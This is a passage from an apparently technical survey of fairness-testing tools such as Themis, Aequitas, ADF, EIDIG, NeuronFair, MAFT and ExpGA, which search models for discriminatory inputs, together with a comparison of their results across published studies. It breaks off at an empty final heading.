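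Other searches drop the comparison between groups. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that read images. Each test shows the model a picture of a person and asks a question that the model cannot answer from the picture, such as whether a person stopped by the police had committed a crime. Any answer except "cannot determine" counts as biased. One agent learns to generate questions that produce biased answers, and a second rewrites them over several turns. The scoring rule gives a clear pass or fail, but a model that answers "yes" for every face would fail even though it treats everyone alike.

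*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026) rewrote each prompt until the answer counted as unsafe, with a limit of five attempts, and collected 262 prompts this way. It also has no paired comparison. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) searched over the instructions to a model acting as a mortgage underwriter and found some that produced a racial gap in approvals, although the standard instructions did not.

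None of these searches chooses its seeds from local explanations. LIME and SHAP explain a number, such as the probability of a class, and a free-text answer does not provide one. A tester could use them to explain the judge's score instead, but each variation of the question would need several new answers and another judgement.

### Telling bias from chance

Three answers per group give limited protection against chance. Suppose half of a model's answers propose a larger share for the founder, regardless of the founder's sex. In about 1 question out of 32, all three answers for one sex will propose it and none for the other will. Staab and colleagues' search tried 5,126 questions about sex. If every question had one feature that appeared in half the answers regardless of sex, about 160 questions would show a perfect split by chance, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring questions would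 tend to keep them.

The tester can screen out most chance differences by collecting new answers. If the tester asked those 160 questions again and required the same split in the same direction, only two or three would pass. CAB's main results are partly protected because they use new answers from nine models that were not involved in the search. But chance differences can still raise the models' scores, and without a control it is hard to know how much of a score such as 1.41 reflects bias.

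*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) includes such a control in an audit of language models' decisions on hiring, lending and emergency care. Alongside comparisons between racial groups, the audit includes placebo comparisons in which all the names come from the same group, so any difference is a false positive. A search could do the same by evolving one set of questions with male and female names and another with two sets of male names. If both searches find equally strong "bias", they are finding noise.

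## How random, symbolic and gradient-based generators work

ExpGA's genetic algorithm is one of several ways to search tabular data for discriminatory instances. Other generators draw inputs at random, solve conditions taken from a decision tree, or follow a neural network's gradients. They all finish with the same flip test but differ in how they choose the next input to check and how much access to the model the tester needs.

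### Themis: sampling at random

Galhotra and colleagues built the earliest of these generators, Themis. The tester supplies a program that Themis can run and a schema, which lists the features and their possible values. Themis then

1. draws a value for every feature uniformly at random,
2. runs the program on this input,
3. tries other values of the protected attribute until one changes the decision or none is left, and
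4. repeats until its estimate of the share of discriminatory inputs is precise enough.

Themis stores every result, so it never runs the same input twice. It can also look for the sets of attributes on which a program discriminates beyond a threshold. If changing race alone changes enough decisions to exceed the threshold, allowing changes to both race and sex must change at least as many. Themis therefore skips every larger set that contains race, which reduces the number of tests by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on average.

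When discriminatory inputs are rare, the stopping rule can also end the search too early. Themis calculates its margin of error as

z√(p(1 − p)/r)

where r is the number of inputs drawn, p is the share of them that is discriminatory, and z depends on the confidence level. If none of the inputs so far is discriminatory, p is zero and so is the margin, which means that Themis stops as soon as it has drawn its minimum sample. With a minimum of 1,000 and a prevalence of one in 10,000, this would happen 90% of the time. A tester who gets a result of zero should raise the minimum and run Themis again.

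### Aequitas: learning from earlier steps

Aequitas also begins by sampling at random, then searches around each discriminatory instance it finds. Its most adaptive version keeps two probabilities for every unprotected feature. One is the chance of changing that feature next, and the other is the chance of lowering its value instead of raising it. At first all features are equally likely, and so are both directions.

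At each step, Aequitas changes one feature by one unit and checks the new record. If a step down succeeds or a step up fails, it raises the chance of stepping down for that feature by a fixed amount. Otherwise, it lowers that chance by the same amount. After a success, it also adds a fixed amount to the probability of choosing that feature, then rescales all the feature probabilities to sum to one. The toy loan model has three unprotected features, so each starts at 33%. If the fixed amount is 0.1, one successful change to hours raises its probability to 39% and lowers the other two to 30%.

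Udeshi and colleagues also describe a version that adapts only the directions and another that adapts nothing. All three versions need only the model's predicted classes, and each step takes two queries when sex is the protected attribute.

The weakness of the adaptive versions is that all the starting points share one set of probabilities. In the toy model, a married profile is discriminatory if 3e + 2h is between 19 and 24. A search can stay in this band only by stepping up from a profile at 19, or by stepping down from a profile at 24. If Aequitas learns to prefer stepping up around the first profile, that preference is wrong for the second. Each success also makes the same choices more likely, so the search tends to return to records it has already tested. When *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* traced the searches on neural networks, Aequitas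 found fewer and fewer new instances as it worked through its starting points, while ADF's total grew steadily.

Aequitas also continues from the changed record even when that record isn't discriminatory, so its search can leave the region it is supposed to explore. KOSEI, a later tool described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, drops the feature probabilities and changes every unprotected feature in turn.

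### SG and AFT: imitating the model with trees

SG (Symbolic Generation) appeared first in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* and then in *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019). It adapts symbolic execution, a way of testing ordinary software. A symbolic execution tool records the conditions that led a program down one path, reverses one of them, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies the new set. That input should send the program down a different path.

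A neural network has no such list of conditions, so SG builds one. It fits a small decision tree to the variations that LIME generates around a record and the model's outputs for them. The record's path through this tree provides the conditions. SG then reverses these conditions one at a time and solves for new records. It keeps the records in a priority queue, and when the next record is discriminatory, it also searches nearby by changing unprotected features.

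For example, take the married applicant A from the genetic example, who has e = 3 and h = 3. Suppose A's path in the tree is "married, education at most 4, hours at most 3", which ends in refusal. Reversing the education condition makes the solver look for a married applicant with education of at least 5 and hours of at most 3. Of the 20 profiles that fit, 8 (40%) are discriminatory, including e = 5 and h = 3. This is twice the share among all married applicants. But the solver can return any profile that fits, including e = 9 and h = 3, which the bank approves whatever the applicant's sex.

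SG and ExpGA both use LIME, but ExpGA needs only a ranking of features and finishes with LIME before the genetic algorithm starts. SG uses LIME throughout the search because it needs an imitation of the model that can produce new records. A bad explanation gives ExpGA one poor seed. In SG, it leads to wrong conditions, and the solver then spends computation satisfying conditions that have little to do with the model.

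This probably happens often with neural networks. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* suggests that SG, despite its solver, did not have a higher success rate than ADF because the explainer is inaccurate on complex models. SG is also slow, since both the explanations and the solver take a lot of computation.

AFT, the generator in *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis*, also approximates the model with decision trees, but it generates inputs by sampling paths through them. Sampling can reach any part of a tree, while SG starts from one record and reverses the conditions on its path. If a tree splits on a protected attribute such as sex and gives different classes on the two sides, the records that reach this split are good candidates for the discrimination check.

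Both tools depend on how well a tree can approximate the model. A standard tree tests one feature at a time, so it can only approximate the toy model's sloping boundary with a staircase. A tree ensemble's boundaries already have this shape, which should make ensembles easier to approximate, although a large ensemble can have far more steps than one tree can reproduce.

### ADF: following the gradient

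ADF (Adversarial Discrimination Finder) is for neural networks and needs white-box access. It uses the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope shows how fast some quantity changes as that feature increases. Computing a gradient takes only about as long as one or two predictions.

ADF differentiates the loss J, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The loss rises as the model becomes less confident in the record's label, so changes that raise the loss usually move a record towards the decision boundary. In the global phase, each step works as follows:

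1. ADF checks whether the record x is discriminatory, and stops if it is.
2. Otherwise, it picks the version x′ with a different value of the protected attribute whose output differs most from that of x.
3. It computes the gradients of the loss, g for x and g′ for x′.
4. For each unprotected feature i, it sets dᵢ = sign(gᵢ) if gᵢ and g′ᵢ have the same sign, and dᵢ = 0 if they do not.
5. It replaces x with clip(x + d), where clipping moves any value outside its permitted range back to the nearest end.

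ADF tries to make the outputs for the two versions of a record diverge until they fall on different sides of the decision boundary. An existing attack on neural networks that pushes one record across the boundary might move both versions across together. In experiments on text, taking both versions into account produced 22% more discriminatory texts than one such attack and 18% more than another.

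The local phase has the opposite aim. The two outputs already differ, so ADF tries to leave them as they are by changing features with little influence. It picks feature i with a probability proportional to

1/(|gᵢ| + |g′ᵢ|)

and moves it one unit up or down at random. Unlike Aequitas, ADF calculates these probabilities separately for each record.

### One gradient step beside one genetic step

In the earlier example, crossover turned two married applicants, A and B, into two discriminatory offspring by swapping their education levels. ADF can start from either applicant alone.

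The bank refuses A whatever A's sex. If refusal is also A's true label, the slopes of the loss with s = 0 are 0.07 for education and 0.05 for hours. With s = 1, they are 0.19 and 0.12. All four are positive, so ADF raises both features by one. The slope for marital status is zero when s = 0 and positive when s = 1, so the signs differ and ADF leaves A's marital status as married. For B, whom the bank approves, the slopes for education and hours are negative, so ADF lowers both.

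| Applicant | Education | Hours | Approval if s = 0 | Approval if s = 1 | Difference | Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0.119 | 0.310 | 0.191 | No |
| A after one step | 4 | 4 | 0.269 | 0.550 | 0.281 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0.731 | 0.900 | 0.169 | No |
| B after one step | 5 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.269 | No |
| B after two steps | 4 | 4 | 0.269 | 0.550 | 0.281 | Yes |

ADF needs one step from A and two from B. It doesn't need a suitable partner to swap with, and the gradient, unlike fitness, shows that A needs a higher score and B a lower one. But both searches end at the same record, while the swap produced two different ones. ADF moves every feature by one unit, so it has few possible routes, and different seeds can easily end at the same record.

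From the new record, the local phase picks hours 46% of the time, education 31% and marital status 23%. Changing hours or education has a 50% chance of producing another discriminatory record, and changing marital status never produces one. ADF's steps therefore succeed 39% of the time, compared with 33% if it chose the three features equally often. The gain is modest, partly because the toy model has only three features.

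The sign rule fails if A is unmarried, because A's marital status then has to change. ADF never changes it, because the slope for marital status is again zero for one version and positive for the other. Instead, ADF keeps raising education and hours, and both versions cross the boundary at the same step. Crossover could solve this by copying "married" from another record, provided selection had kept A.

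ADF can also move a pair away from the decision boundary, because its published procedure computes the loss from the record's true label, not the model's prediction. If the bank wrongly refuses someone, raising the loss lowers the probability of approval still further. The Census model in ADF's experiments was 88% accurate, so this could affect about one seed in eight.

### EIDIG and momentum

EIDIG, the tool Zhang and Zhang present in *Efficient white-box fairness testing through gradient search*, keeps ADF's two phases but differentiates the model's output directly instead of going through the loss, which saves computation. According to Wang and colleagues, who built MAFT on the same procedure, EIDIG lowers the model's confidence in the class it currently predicts. This also avoids ADF's problem with wrongly classified records.

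In the global phase, EIDIG adds momentum, a running total of past gradients:

mₜ = 0.5·mₜ₋₁ + ∇P(x)

Here P is the probability of the predicted class, and ∇P(x) is its gradient. EIDIG keeps one total for each version of the record. Where the two totals have the same sign for a feature, it moves that feature one unit in the opposite direction, which lowers P.

Momentum prevents one unusual slope from reversing the search. If a feature's total is 0.4 and its next slope is −0.1, the old total is halved to 0.2 and the slope is added, giving 0.1. The new total is still positive, so the feature keeps moving in the same direction. In the toy model, the slopes never change sign, so momentum would make no difference.

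The local phase takes many small steps, and the gradients change little between steps. EIDIG therefore reuses its feature probabilities and, in Wang and colleagues' settings, recalculates them only every five steps. This makes it faster, but the probabilities can be slightly out of date. Wang and colleagues found that EIDIG's success rate was a little lower than ADF's and attribute the difference to this reuse.

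### NeuronFair and biased neurons

In *NeuronFair*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined the network's neurons instead of its output. They noticed that changing the protected attribute strongly affects the same neurons across records, and that setting those neurons to zero makes the network discriminate less.

To find biased neurons, NeuronFair runs the network on many pairs of records that differ only in the protected attribute. It calculates the average change in each neuron's activation, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and selects the layer that reacts most strongly overall. Within that layer, it sets a threshold equal to the share of neurons that exceed it, and treats those neurons as biased. In one example with a layer of 64 neurons, the threshold was 0.33 and about a third of the neurons exceeded it.

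The search then tries to increase

J = −Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(x′) · log fₖ(x)

where fₖ is the activation of neuron k in the chosen layer. The weight wₖ is 1 for biased neurons and 0 for most of the others. NeuronFair also gives a weight of 1 to a random 5% of the layer and redraws this group from time to time, so that the search doesn't always follow the same route.

NeuronFair adds the gradients for the two versions, with some momentum, and moves each unprotected feature in the direction of the sum, even when the gradients' signs disagree. If we apply this rule to the loss in the toy model, the unmarried version of A has a slope of zero for one sex and a positive slope for the other, so the sum is positive. One step makes A married and raises education and hours to 4, which gives a discriminatory instance that ADF could never reach from the same seed.

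In the local phase, NeuronFair also favours features with small gradients, but it can change several at once. It follows the sign of the gradient, while ADF chooses the direction at random.

### When gradients vanish

A zero gradient can't guide the search. Gradients become zero when probabilities are saturated, as in the earlier version of the toy model with its score multiplied by 10. In that model, applicant B scores 10 with s = 0 and 22 with s = 1. A score of 22 gives an approval probability so close to 1 that the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks rounds it to exactly 1. The computed slope is therefore zero for s = 1, but still slightly negative for s = 0. Because the signs differ, ADF leaves B unchanged in all ten attempts.

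EIDIG uses the gradient of the output instead of the loss, but this does not help here because the output is just as flat. Momentum can carry a search across a flat area only if the search has already built up speed, and B starts on one. NeuronFair differentiates only as far as the chosen layer. Zheng and colleagues argue that this shorter path makes vanishing gradients less likely. It also avoids the last stage of the network, where probabilities saturate.

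A tester with white-box access can check for the problem before a long run by computing the gradients for a few hundred seeds and counting the zeros. If there are many, a simple fix is to differentiate the score before the network turns it into a probability. In the toy model, the score has the same slopes everywhere, however confident the model is.

### Categories are not numbers

A gradient step relies on a one-unit change in a feature being meaningful. This holds for hours or education, but occupation and country codes are usually in an arbitrary order.

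In ADF's own Census example, the seed had the code 100 for native country, which stands for a missing value. The gradient was negative, so ADF subtracted one and got 99. No country has that code, so ADF clipped it to 39, the highest valid code. ADF counted the new record, which was discriminatory, but the person's country of origin had been determined by the order of the country codes. Clipping keeps each value in its range without checking whether the whole record makes sense. *Latent Imitator* (2023) searches with a generative model to produce more natural records.

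The same example shows how the local phase can produce near-duplicates. Weekly hours had the smallest influence on the output, so ADF had a 61% chance of choosing it as the attribute to change. The next discriminatory case it found was the same person working 40 hours instead of 41.

One-hot encoding avoids imposing an arbitrary order on categories by giving each its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. But a step that raises two occupation columns at once produces a person with two occupations. One-hot encoding can also make the search much less effective. On a version of COMPAS with 400 columns, Zheng and colleagues found that ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair had success rates between 1.6% and 2.3%. About 2% of randomly sampled inputs were discriminatory, so the gradients gave almost no advantage. All three had success rates above 15% on the other datasets. Zheng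 and colleagues suspect that the sparse encoding explains NeuronFair's poor result.

A better step for a categorical feature would try each of the other categories and keep the one that changes the output most. This takes one query per category, which is practical for marital status but less so for a feature with 40 countries.

### MAFT: gradients without access

MAFT replaces EIDIG's gradients with the estimates described earlier, which use only output probabilities. Each estimate takes n + 1 queries for a record with n features. If the protected attribute has two values, a global step needs two estimates and a two-query check, or 2n + 4 queries in total. That is 28 queries for Census, which has 12 features, and 278 for MEPS15, which has 137. Storing the outputs from the check would save two queries per step.

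MAFT works over a wide range of h, the amount by which it raises each feature. Wang and colleagues tried values from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10. At 10⁻⁶ or less, rounding errors swamped the change in output and MAFT did worse than ADF. From just above 10⁻⁵ up to 10, the results were stable, although the success rate dropped at 10. They recommend h = 1, the smallest difference between two values in their datasets. With h = 1, the estimated slopes for applicant A with s = 0 are 0.079 for education and 0.049 for hours, while the true slopes are 0.063 and 0.042. These errors don't affect the global phase, which uses only the signs of the slopes.

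Setting h to 1 also helps with a real service, which may reject an education level of 3.001. Even then, some of MAFT's queries are invalid, because it raises features already at their maximum. For a married applicant in the toy model, it would send a query with a marital status of 2. A local model will usually return a number, but a loan service would probably return an error. The tester could fix this by lowering these features instead.

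If a service returns only predicted classes, Wang and colleagues suggest assigning the predicted class a probability of 1. They call this coarse, and it often fails completely. For example, raising any one of A's features by one unit leaves the decision unchanged, so every estimated slope is zero and the search has no direction to follow.

### Models without useful gradients

Tree ensembles cause a similar problem even when the tester has full access to the model. Their output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold in one of the trees, then jumps. The true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair cannot use it. MAFT can detect a jump if a threshold lies within one unit of the record, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on fully connected networks.

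The tester can instead train a neural network on the same data and search that network. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) present *FairLint-DL*, a code-editor plug-in that trains a small network on a dataset and runs a gradient-guided search on it. They intend it as an early warning before a developer has chosen a model, and they caution that the bias it detects may differ from that of the final model. A tester who already has the final model can use the same approach to generate candidates and then check each one on that model. If the final model is a service that returns only classes, the network can be the substitute model mentioned earlier.

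The table below compares the generators for a protected attribute with two values and records with n features. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari group MAFT with the white-box tools, although it needs only the model's output probabilities.

| Generator | Access | Guidance | Cost per step | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | Classes | None | 2 queries | Any, including label-only services |
| Aequitas | Classes | Earlier successes | 2 queries | Any, including label-only services |
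| SG | Model outputs | Reversed conditions from a local tree | 2 queries, plus LIME's variations and a solver | Tree ensembles and other models that a small tree imitates well |
| AFT | Model outputs | Sampled paths through approximating trees | 2 queries, plus those for building the trees | Tree ensembles and other models that trees imitate well |
| ExpGA | Probabilities | Fitness | 2 queries, after LIME or SHAP has chosen the seeds | Networks and tree ensembles |
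| ADF | Gradients | Slope of the loss | 2 predictions and 2 gradients | Differentiable networks |
| EIDIG | Gradients | Slope of the output, with momentum | As ADF, but with new gradients only every few local steps | Differentiable networks |
| NeuronFair | Gradients and activations | Biased neurons | 2 predictions and 2 shorter gradients | Differentiable networks |
| MAFT | Probabilities | Estimated slope of the output | 2n + 4 queries in the global phase, fewer on average in the local phase | Networks behind an interface that returns probabilities |

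## Comparing the generators on the same models

Three studies compared ExpGA with other generators on the same tabular models, and its ranking varied. Fan and colleagues gave each generator one hour, and ExpGA came first of four. Quan and colleagues gave each generator the same seeds and step limits, and ExpGA came fifth of six. Du and Chen had each generator produce 10,000 different inputs, and ExpGA came fourth of six in their test for sex discrimination on Adult, the same data as Census. The choice of budget explains only part of the disagreement.

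### One hour for each generator

Fan and colleagues averaged their results over 30 runs. The table below covers a neural network trained on Census, with sex as the protected attribute. The last column shows how long each generator would take to test 10,000 inputs if it kept the same pace.

| Generator | Inputs tested | Instances found | Success rate | Time for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
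| ExpGA | 491,323 | 141,049 | 28.7% | 73 seconds |
| ADF | 116,119 | 24,974 | 21.5% | 5 minutes |
| Aequitas | 85,629 | 1,797 | 2.1% | 7 minutes |
| SG | 7,070 | 871 | 12.3% | 85 minutes |

ExpGA found 5.6 times as many discriminatory instances as ADF. Most of this lead came from speed, since ExpGA tested 4.2 times as many inputs and its success rate was 1.3 times as high. Speed also explains most of its lead over SG, since it tested 69 times as many inputs with 2.3 times the success rate. Its lead over Aequitas came mainly from its success rate, which was almost 14 times as high, though it also tested about six times as many inputs.

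Fan and colleagues also tested random forests and support vector machines (SVMs, classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin). ADF needs gradients, so it could not run on either. The table gives the number of instances found, with the success rate in brackets, for some of these models and for one neural network.

| Model, dataset and attribute | ExpGA | SG | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|
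| Forest, Census, sex | 156,259 (56.9%) | 595 (5.5%) | 1,210 (2.1%) |
| Forest, German Credit, sex | 4,247 (20.9%) | 2,192 (30.2%) | 148 (4.6%) |
| Forest, German Credit, age | 3,673 (36.1%) | 2,654 (41.8%) | 153 (17.6%) |
| Forest, Bank, age | 8,885 (67.0%) | 2,530 (65.4%) | 941 (23.8%) |
| SVM, Census, sex | 145,226 (18.1%) | 0 (0%) | 386 (0.4%) |
| SVM, German Credit, age | 9,377 (44.5%) | 1,918 (24.1%) | 8,419 (15.8%) |
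| SVM, Bank, age | 29,574 (69.2%) | 248 (33.3%) | 41 (0.1%) |
| Network, Bank, age | 27,099 (57.9%) | 2,592 (68.6%) | 2,915 (19.7%) |

ExpGA found the most discriminatory instances in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and protected attribute. Its narrowest lead was on the German Credit SVM with age as the protected attribute, where Aequitas tested 2.5 times as many inputs and found almost as many instances.

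SG had a higher success rate than ExpGA in three of the 18 combinations: age on the Bank network, and both sex and age on the German Credit forest. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the one-hour time limit. They say ExpGA's success rate had not settled by then and overtook SG's when they extended the run to two hours, but they give no figures for the longer run. On the Bank network, if ExpGA tested as many inputs in the second hour as in the first, its success rate in that hour must have been above 79% to bring its overall rate past SG's 68.6%. This is possible if the population was still improving, but it means ExpGA's success rate depends a lot on when the tester stops.

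### The same seeds and limits

Quan and colleagues tested six-layer neural networks on five datasets, with 16 choices of protected attribute, including pairs such as age and sex. Each generator started from 1,000 seeds and ran for at most 10 rounds per seed in the global phase and 1,000 steps per starting point in the local phase. The table shows averages on ordinary models, before any repair for fairness. LIMI, the tool from *Latent Imitator*, searches with a generative model.

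| Generator | Instances found | Seconds | Instances per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRFT | 358,843 | 68 | 5,246 |
| EIDIG | 145,420 | 11,457 | 12.7 |
| ADF | 140,958 | 40,573 | 3.5 |
| NeuronFair | 138,038 | 33,528 | 4.1 |
| ExpGA | 13,827 | 22,035 | 0.6 |
| LIMI | 11,849 | 1,560 | 7.6 |

Quan and colleagues write that GRFT found more instances than every other method on every dataset and attribute combination, but their results include two exceptions. On Bank, GRFT found 138,389 instances, while the three gradient-based tools found between 198,884 and 257,761. On Census, with age and race as a pair, GRFT found 285,600, fewer than EIDIG (324,551), ADF and NeuronFair.

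The comparison also included models repaired with six earlier methods. GRFT found the most discriminatory instances in 21 of the 28 combinations of repair method and dataset with reported results, and four of its seven losses were on Bank. So GRFT usually finds the most instances, but a tester with a model like the one for Bank should also try a gradient-based tool.

Another of GRFT's losses was to ExpGA, on COMPAS models repaired by Faire, a method that weakens neurons linked to the protected attribute. ExpGA found 4,021 instances, GRFT found 468, and no other tool found more than 199. ExpGA's result is hard to interpret because it is more than 16 times the average of 243 that ExpGA found in the ordinary COMPAS models. If the repair had created that many more instances, GRFT's count should have risen more too, but it rose only from 372 to 468. Quan and colleagues don't explain ExpGA's figure,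 so the experiment should be rerun before anyone relies on it.

ExpGA also did better on some models, despite its low overall average. For sex on the ordinary COMPAS models, it found 272 instances, second only to GRFT's 382. COMPAS results hardly affect the average because they are in the hundreds, while Census counts are often in the hundreds of thousands. On Census models repaired with Quan and colleagues' method, ExpGA found 602 instances, while ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair found between 7 and 17. But it found none on Bank and German Credit models repaired the same way.

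Under the same limits, the tools can run very different numbers of tests. EIDIG's global phase found an average of 434 starting points per dataset, which allowed up to 434,000 local steps. GRFT's found 3,848, which allowed about 3.8 million. The table averages over the 16 choices of protected attribute, but averaging by dataset, as for the starting points, gives totals of about 151,000 instances for EIDIG and 306,000 for GRFT. If both tools used all their steps, EIDIG found a new instance about every 3 local steps and GRFT about every 13. GRFT finds more instances in total because it can run far more tests in far less time. A tester limited to a fixed number of tests might well prefer EIDIG.

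### The same number of inputs

Du and Chen's comparison is the closest to neutral, because their own framework, CausalFT, works with any generator, so they had little reason to favour one. The table shows the success rates on Adult without CausalFT, averaged over ten runs, and includes BREAM, another black-box generator.

| Generator | Five-layer network, sex | Five-layer network, race | Logistic regression, sex | Random forest, sex | Random forest, race |
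|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronFair | 32.5% | 38.0% | 18.5% | 17.9% | 18.1% |
| EIDIG | 30.8% | 36.2% | 18.2% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| ADF | 27.2% | 33.6% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| ExpGA | 26.7% | 22.2% | 18.1% | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| BREAM | 25.0% | 28.5% | 16.9% | 17.3% | 17.8% |
| SG | 22.6% | 22.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% | 14.0% |

The differences are much smaller than in the other two studies. With sex as the protected attribute, the best success rate on the neural network is only 1.4 times the worst. ExpGA does much worse than the gradient-based tools for race on the network, but about as well on logistic regression.

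A random forest has no neurons or useful gradients, so Du and Chen adapted the white-box tools to use Gini importance, which measures how much a feature helps the trees separate the classes. The 17.9% in the NeuronFair row for random forests is therefore the success rate of a modified tool that has little in common with the original.

Du and Chen also compared how long the generators took to produce 10,000 inputs. NeuronFair was the fastest on both of their neural networks and on logistic regression, while ExpGA was the slowest on logistic regression. Logistic regression makes predictions quickly, so LIME's explanations may have taken most of ExpGA's time. But in Quan and colleagues' experiments, NeuronFair was one of the slowest tools.

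### How the budget changes the ranking

A one-hour limit favours fast generators, and a limit of 10,000 inputs removes that advantage. At the pace Fan and colleagues measured on Census, SG would need almost an hour and a half for 10,000 inputs, and ExpGA little more than a minute. Limiting both ExpGA and ADF to 10,000 inputs would therefore reduce ExpGA's lead from 5.6 times as many instances to 1.3 times. Du and Chen found the two about equal, so most of the difference between the studies' comparisons of ExpGA and ADF comes from the budget.

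Stopping at 10,000 inputs may also understate what ExpGA's genetic algorithm can do in a longer run. With a population of about 200, it reaches that limit after 50 rounds, and Fan and colleagues say its success rate on Bank kept rising for more than an hour.

Limits on steps can change the ranking too. Wang and colleagues gave MAFT, ADF, EIDIG and Aequitas the same limits on seeds and steps. MAFT found almost 15 times as many instances as Aequitas, but 28% fewer per second. Their figures also imply that Aequitas found instances about 2.4 times as fast as ADF. But in Fan and colleagues' one-hour runs on neural networks, ADF found six times as many instances as Aequitas. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the numbers of instances that ADF, EIDIG and MAFT found, so small gaps between these three are not a good reason to choose one over another.

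The budget doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ for random forests. Fan and colleagues and Du and Chen all tested forests of 100 trees on Census, with sex protected. ExpGA's success rate was 56.9% in one study and 15.3% in the other, while SG's was 5.5% and 13.9%. Different counting methods may be part of the reason. When Du and Chen count pairs, they include only those in which at least one record comes from the original test data. If they also applied this rule to the success rates, they would have excluded many instances that Fan and colleagues would have counted.

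### ExpGA ran differently in the two studies

The largest disagreement is between the results of Fan and colleagues and those of Quan and colleagues, mainly for ExpGA. For neural networks, ADF found an average of 3.7 instances per second in the first study and 3.5 in the second, while ExpGA found 15.1 and 0.6. The studies used different computers and a different mix of datasets and attributes, but a slower computer would also have slowed ADF.

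The step limit is unlikely to be the main cause. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 seeds passed ExpGA's filter and the genetic algorithm then ran for 1,000 rounds. It would test up to 200,000 inputs, and at the 28.7% success rate that Fan and colleagues measured for sex on Census, it would find about 57,000 instances. Quan and colleagues report 2,831. For sex on German Credit, they report none, while Fan and colleagues found 65,009.

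The results on text differ in a similar way. Fan and colleagues tested for gender discrimination on SST film reviews, and ExpGA took 14.6 seconds to find each discriminatory instance. When Quan and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a similar type of network, ExpGA took 220.5 seconds per instance. It found eight in 1,764 seconds, while GRFT found 298 in 1,545 seconds.

Quan and colleagues blame ExpGA's poor results on a lack of good seeds, which could be due to the threshold ε. Fan and colleagues chose ε to suit their own models, and if the protected attribute ranks lower in another model's explanations, the same threshold may admit almost no seeds. Quan and colleagues say they used the best settings from each tool's paper, but Fan and colleagues give no value of ε for COMPAS or LSAC. A tester should therefore set ε again for every model and check how many seeds pass before starting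 a long run.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Quan and colleagues do not report how many seeds passed. Differences between the programs could also matter. GRFT is faster partly because it uses batching, and ExpGA may have taken 22,035 seconds partly because it does not.

Fan and colleagues repeated their experiment 30 times and found that ExpGA was significantly faster per instance than the other tools. Quan and colleagues averaged ten runs and also report significant differences under most settings. These tests show that luck within the search did not cause the results, but not whether someone else's setup of the same tool would reproduce them.

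### Attributes with more values

ExpGA's speed also depends on the protected attribute. In an hour on the Census network, it tested 491,323 inputs for sex, 90,303 for race and 43,465 for age. ADF's counts fell less, from 116,119 for sex to 47,296 for race and 40,135 for age. ExpGA was therefore more than four times as fast as ADF for sex, but only 8% faster for age.

The likely reason is that each check takes more queries when the attribute has more values. Census has two values for sex and five for race, and fairness testers often use versions that divide age into nine bands. If ExpGA makes one query per value, it made roughly 980,000 queries for sex, 450,000 for race and 390,000 for age. These totals are much closer together than the numbers of inputs, which suggests that the program tries every value, although Fan and colleagues' written procedure describes only a pair.

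More values also give the model more chances to change its decision. ExpGA's success rate was 28.7% for sex, 33.4% for race and 67.8% for age. The higher rate for age does not necessarily mean that the model depends more on age than on sex. Changing two attributes together has a similar effect. In Quan and colleagues' results for Census, ADF found 229,544 instances for age, 50,331 for sex and 313,364 for both together. Comparisons between generators are therefore fair only if they all check the same values.

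### Counting duplicates

Suppose a search makes 1,000 tests but repeats some inputs, so that only 600 are distinct. If 150 of the distinct inputs are discriminatory and the search tests each of these twice, then 300 of the 1,000 tests find discrimination. The success rate could be

- 30%, if the tester counts every test (300 out of 1,000),
- 25%, if the tester counts only distinct inputs (150 out of 600), or
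- 15%, if the tester divides distinct instances by all tests (150 out of 1,000).

Du and Chen count only distinct inputs. Fan and colleagues add an instance to ExpGA's list only if it is new, but they divide by the number of inputs they check, which may include repeats. If so, their rate is of the third kind and would be higher under Du and Chen's method. Quan and colleagues report instance counts but no success rates.

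None of the three studies removes the near-duplicates described earlier.

### Does ExpGA find more varied instances?

Fan and colleagues also concluded that ExpGA's instances were the most diverse, based on the two-dimensional plot of 1,000 instances per generator described earlier. They drew the plot using principal component analysis, which reduces the features to the few directions in which the records vary most.

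Apart from the outliers, the plot is weak evidence for several reasons. If the 13 features of Census varied equally and independently, two directions would show only 15% of the variation. Real features are correlated, so the plot probably shows more, but Fan and colleagues don't report the share. A feature with a wide range can also dominate the plot unless the tester rescales the features first. It's also unclear which test the points came from. SG found only 871 instances for sex and 588 for race on the Census network in the one-hour runs, so neither run could have supplied 1,000 points.

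The conclusion is still plausible. ExpGA's instances should be more spread out because it combines features from different people, while ADF and Aequitas make small changes around each starting point. The plot supports that claim, but it doesn't show that ExpGA found more kinds of discrimination. Quan and colleagues point out that even grouping instances into clusters doesn't directly reveal what causes a model's unfairness.

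It is more useful to compare how many instances each tool finds that the others miss. From 1,000 Census seeds, Quan and colleagues report that GRFT found 72,729 instances that ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair did not, and only 259 that at least one of them also found. They left ExpGA out of this comparison. If two tools each picked 70,000 instances at random from a pool of one million, they would have about 4,900 in common. The smaller overlap here suggests that the pool is much larger or that the tools search different parts of it. Either way, a tester who runs a second generator will probably find many instances that the first one missed.

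### Whether anyone has repeated the results

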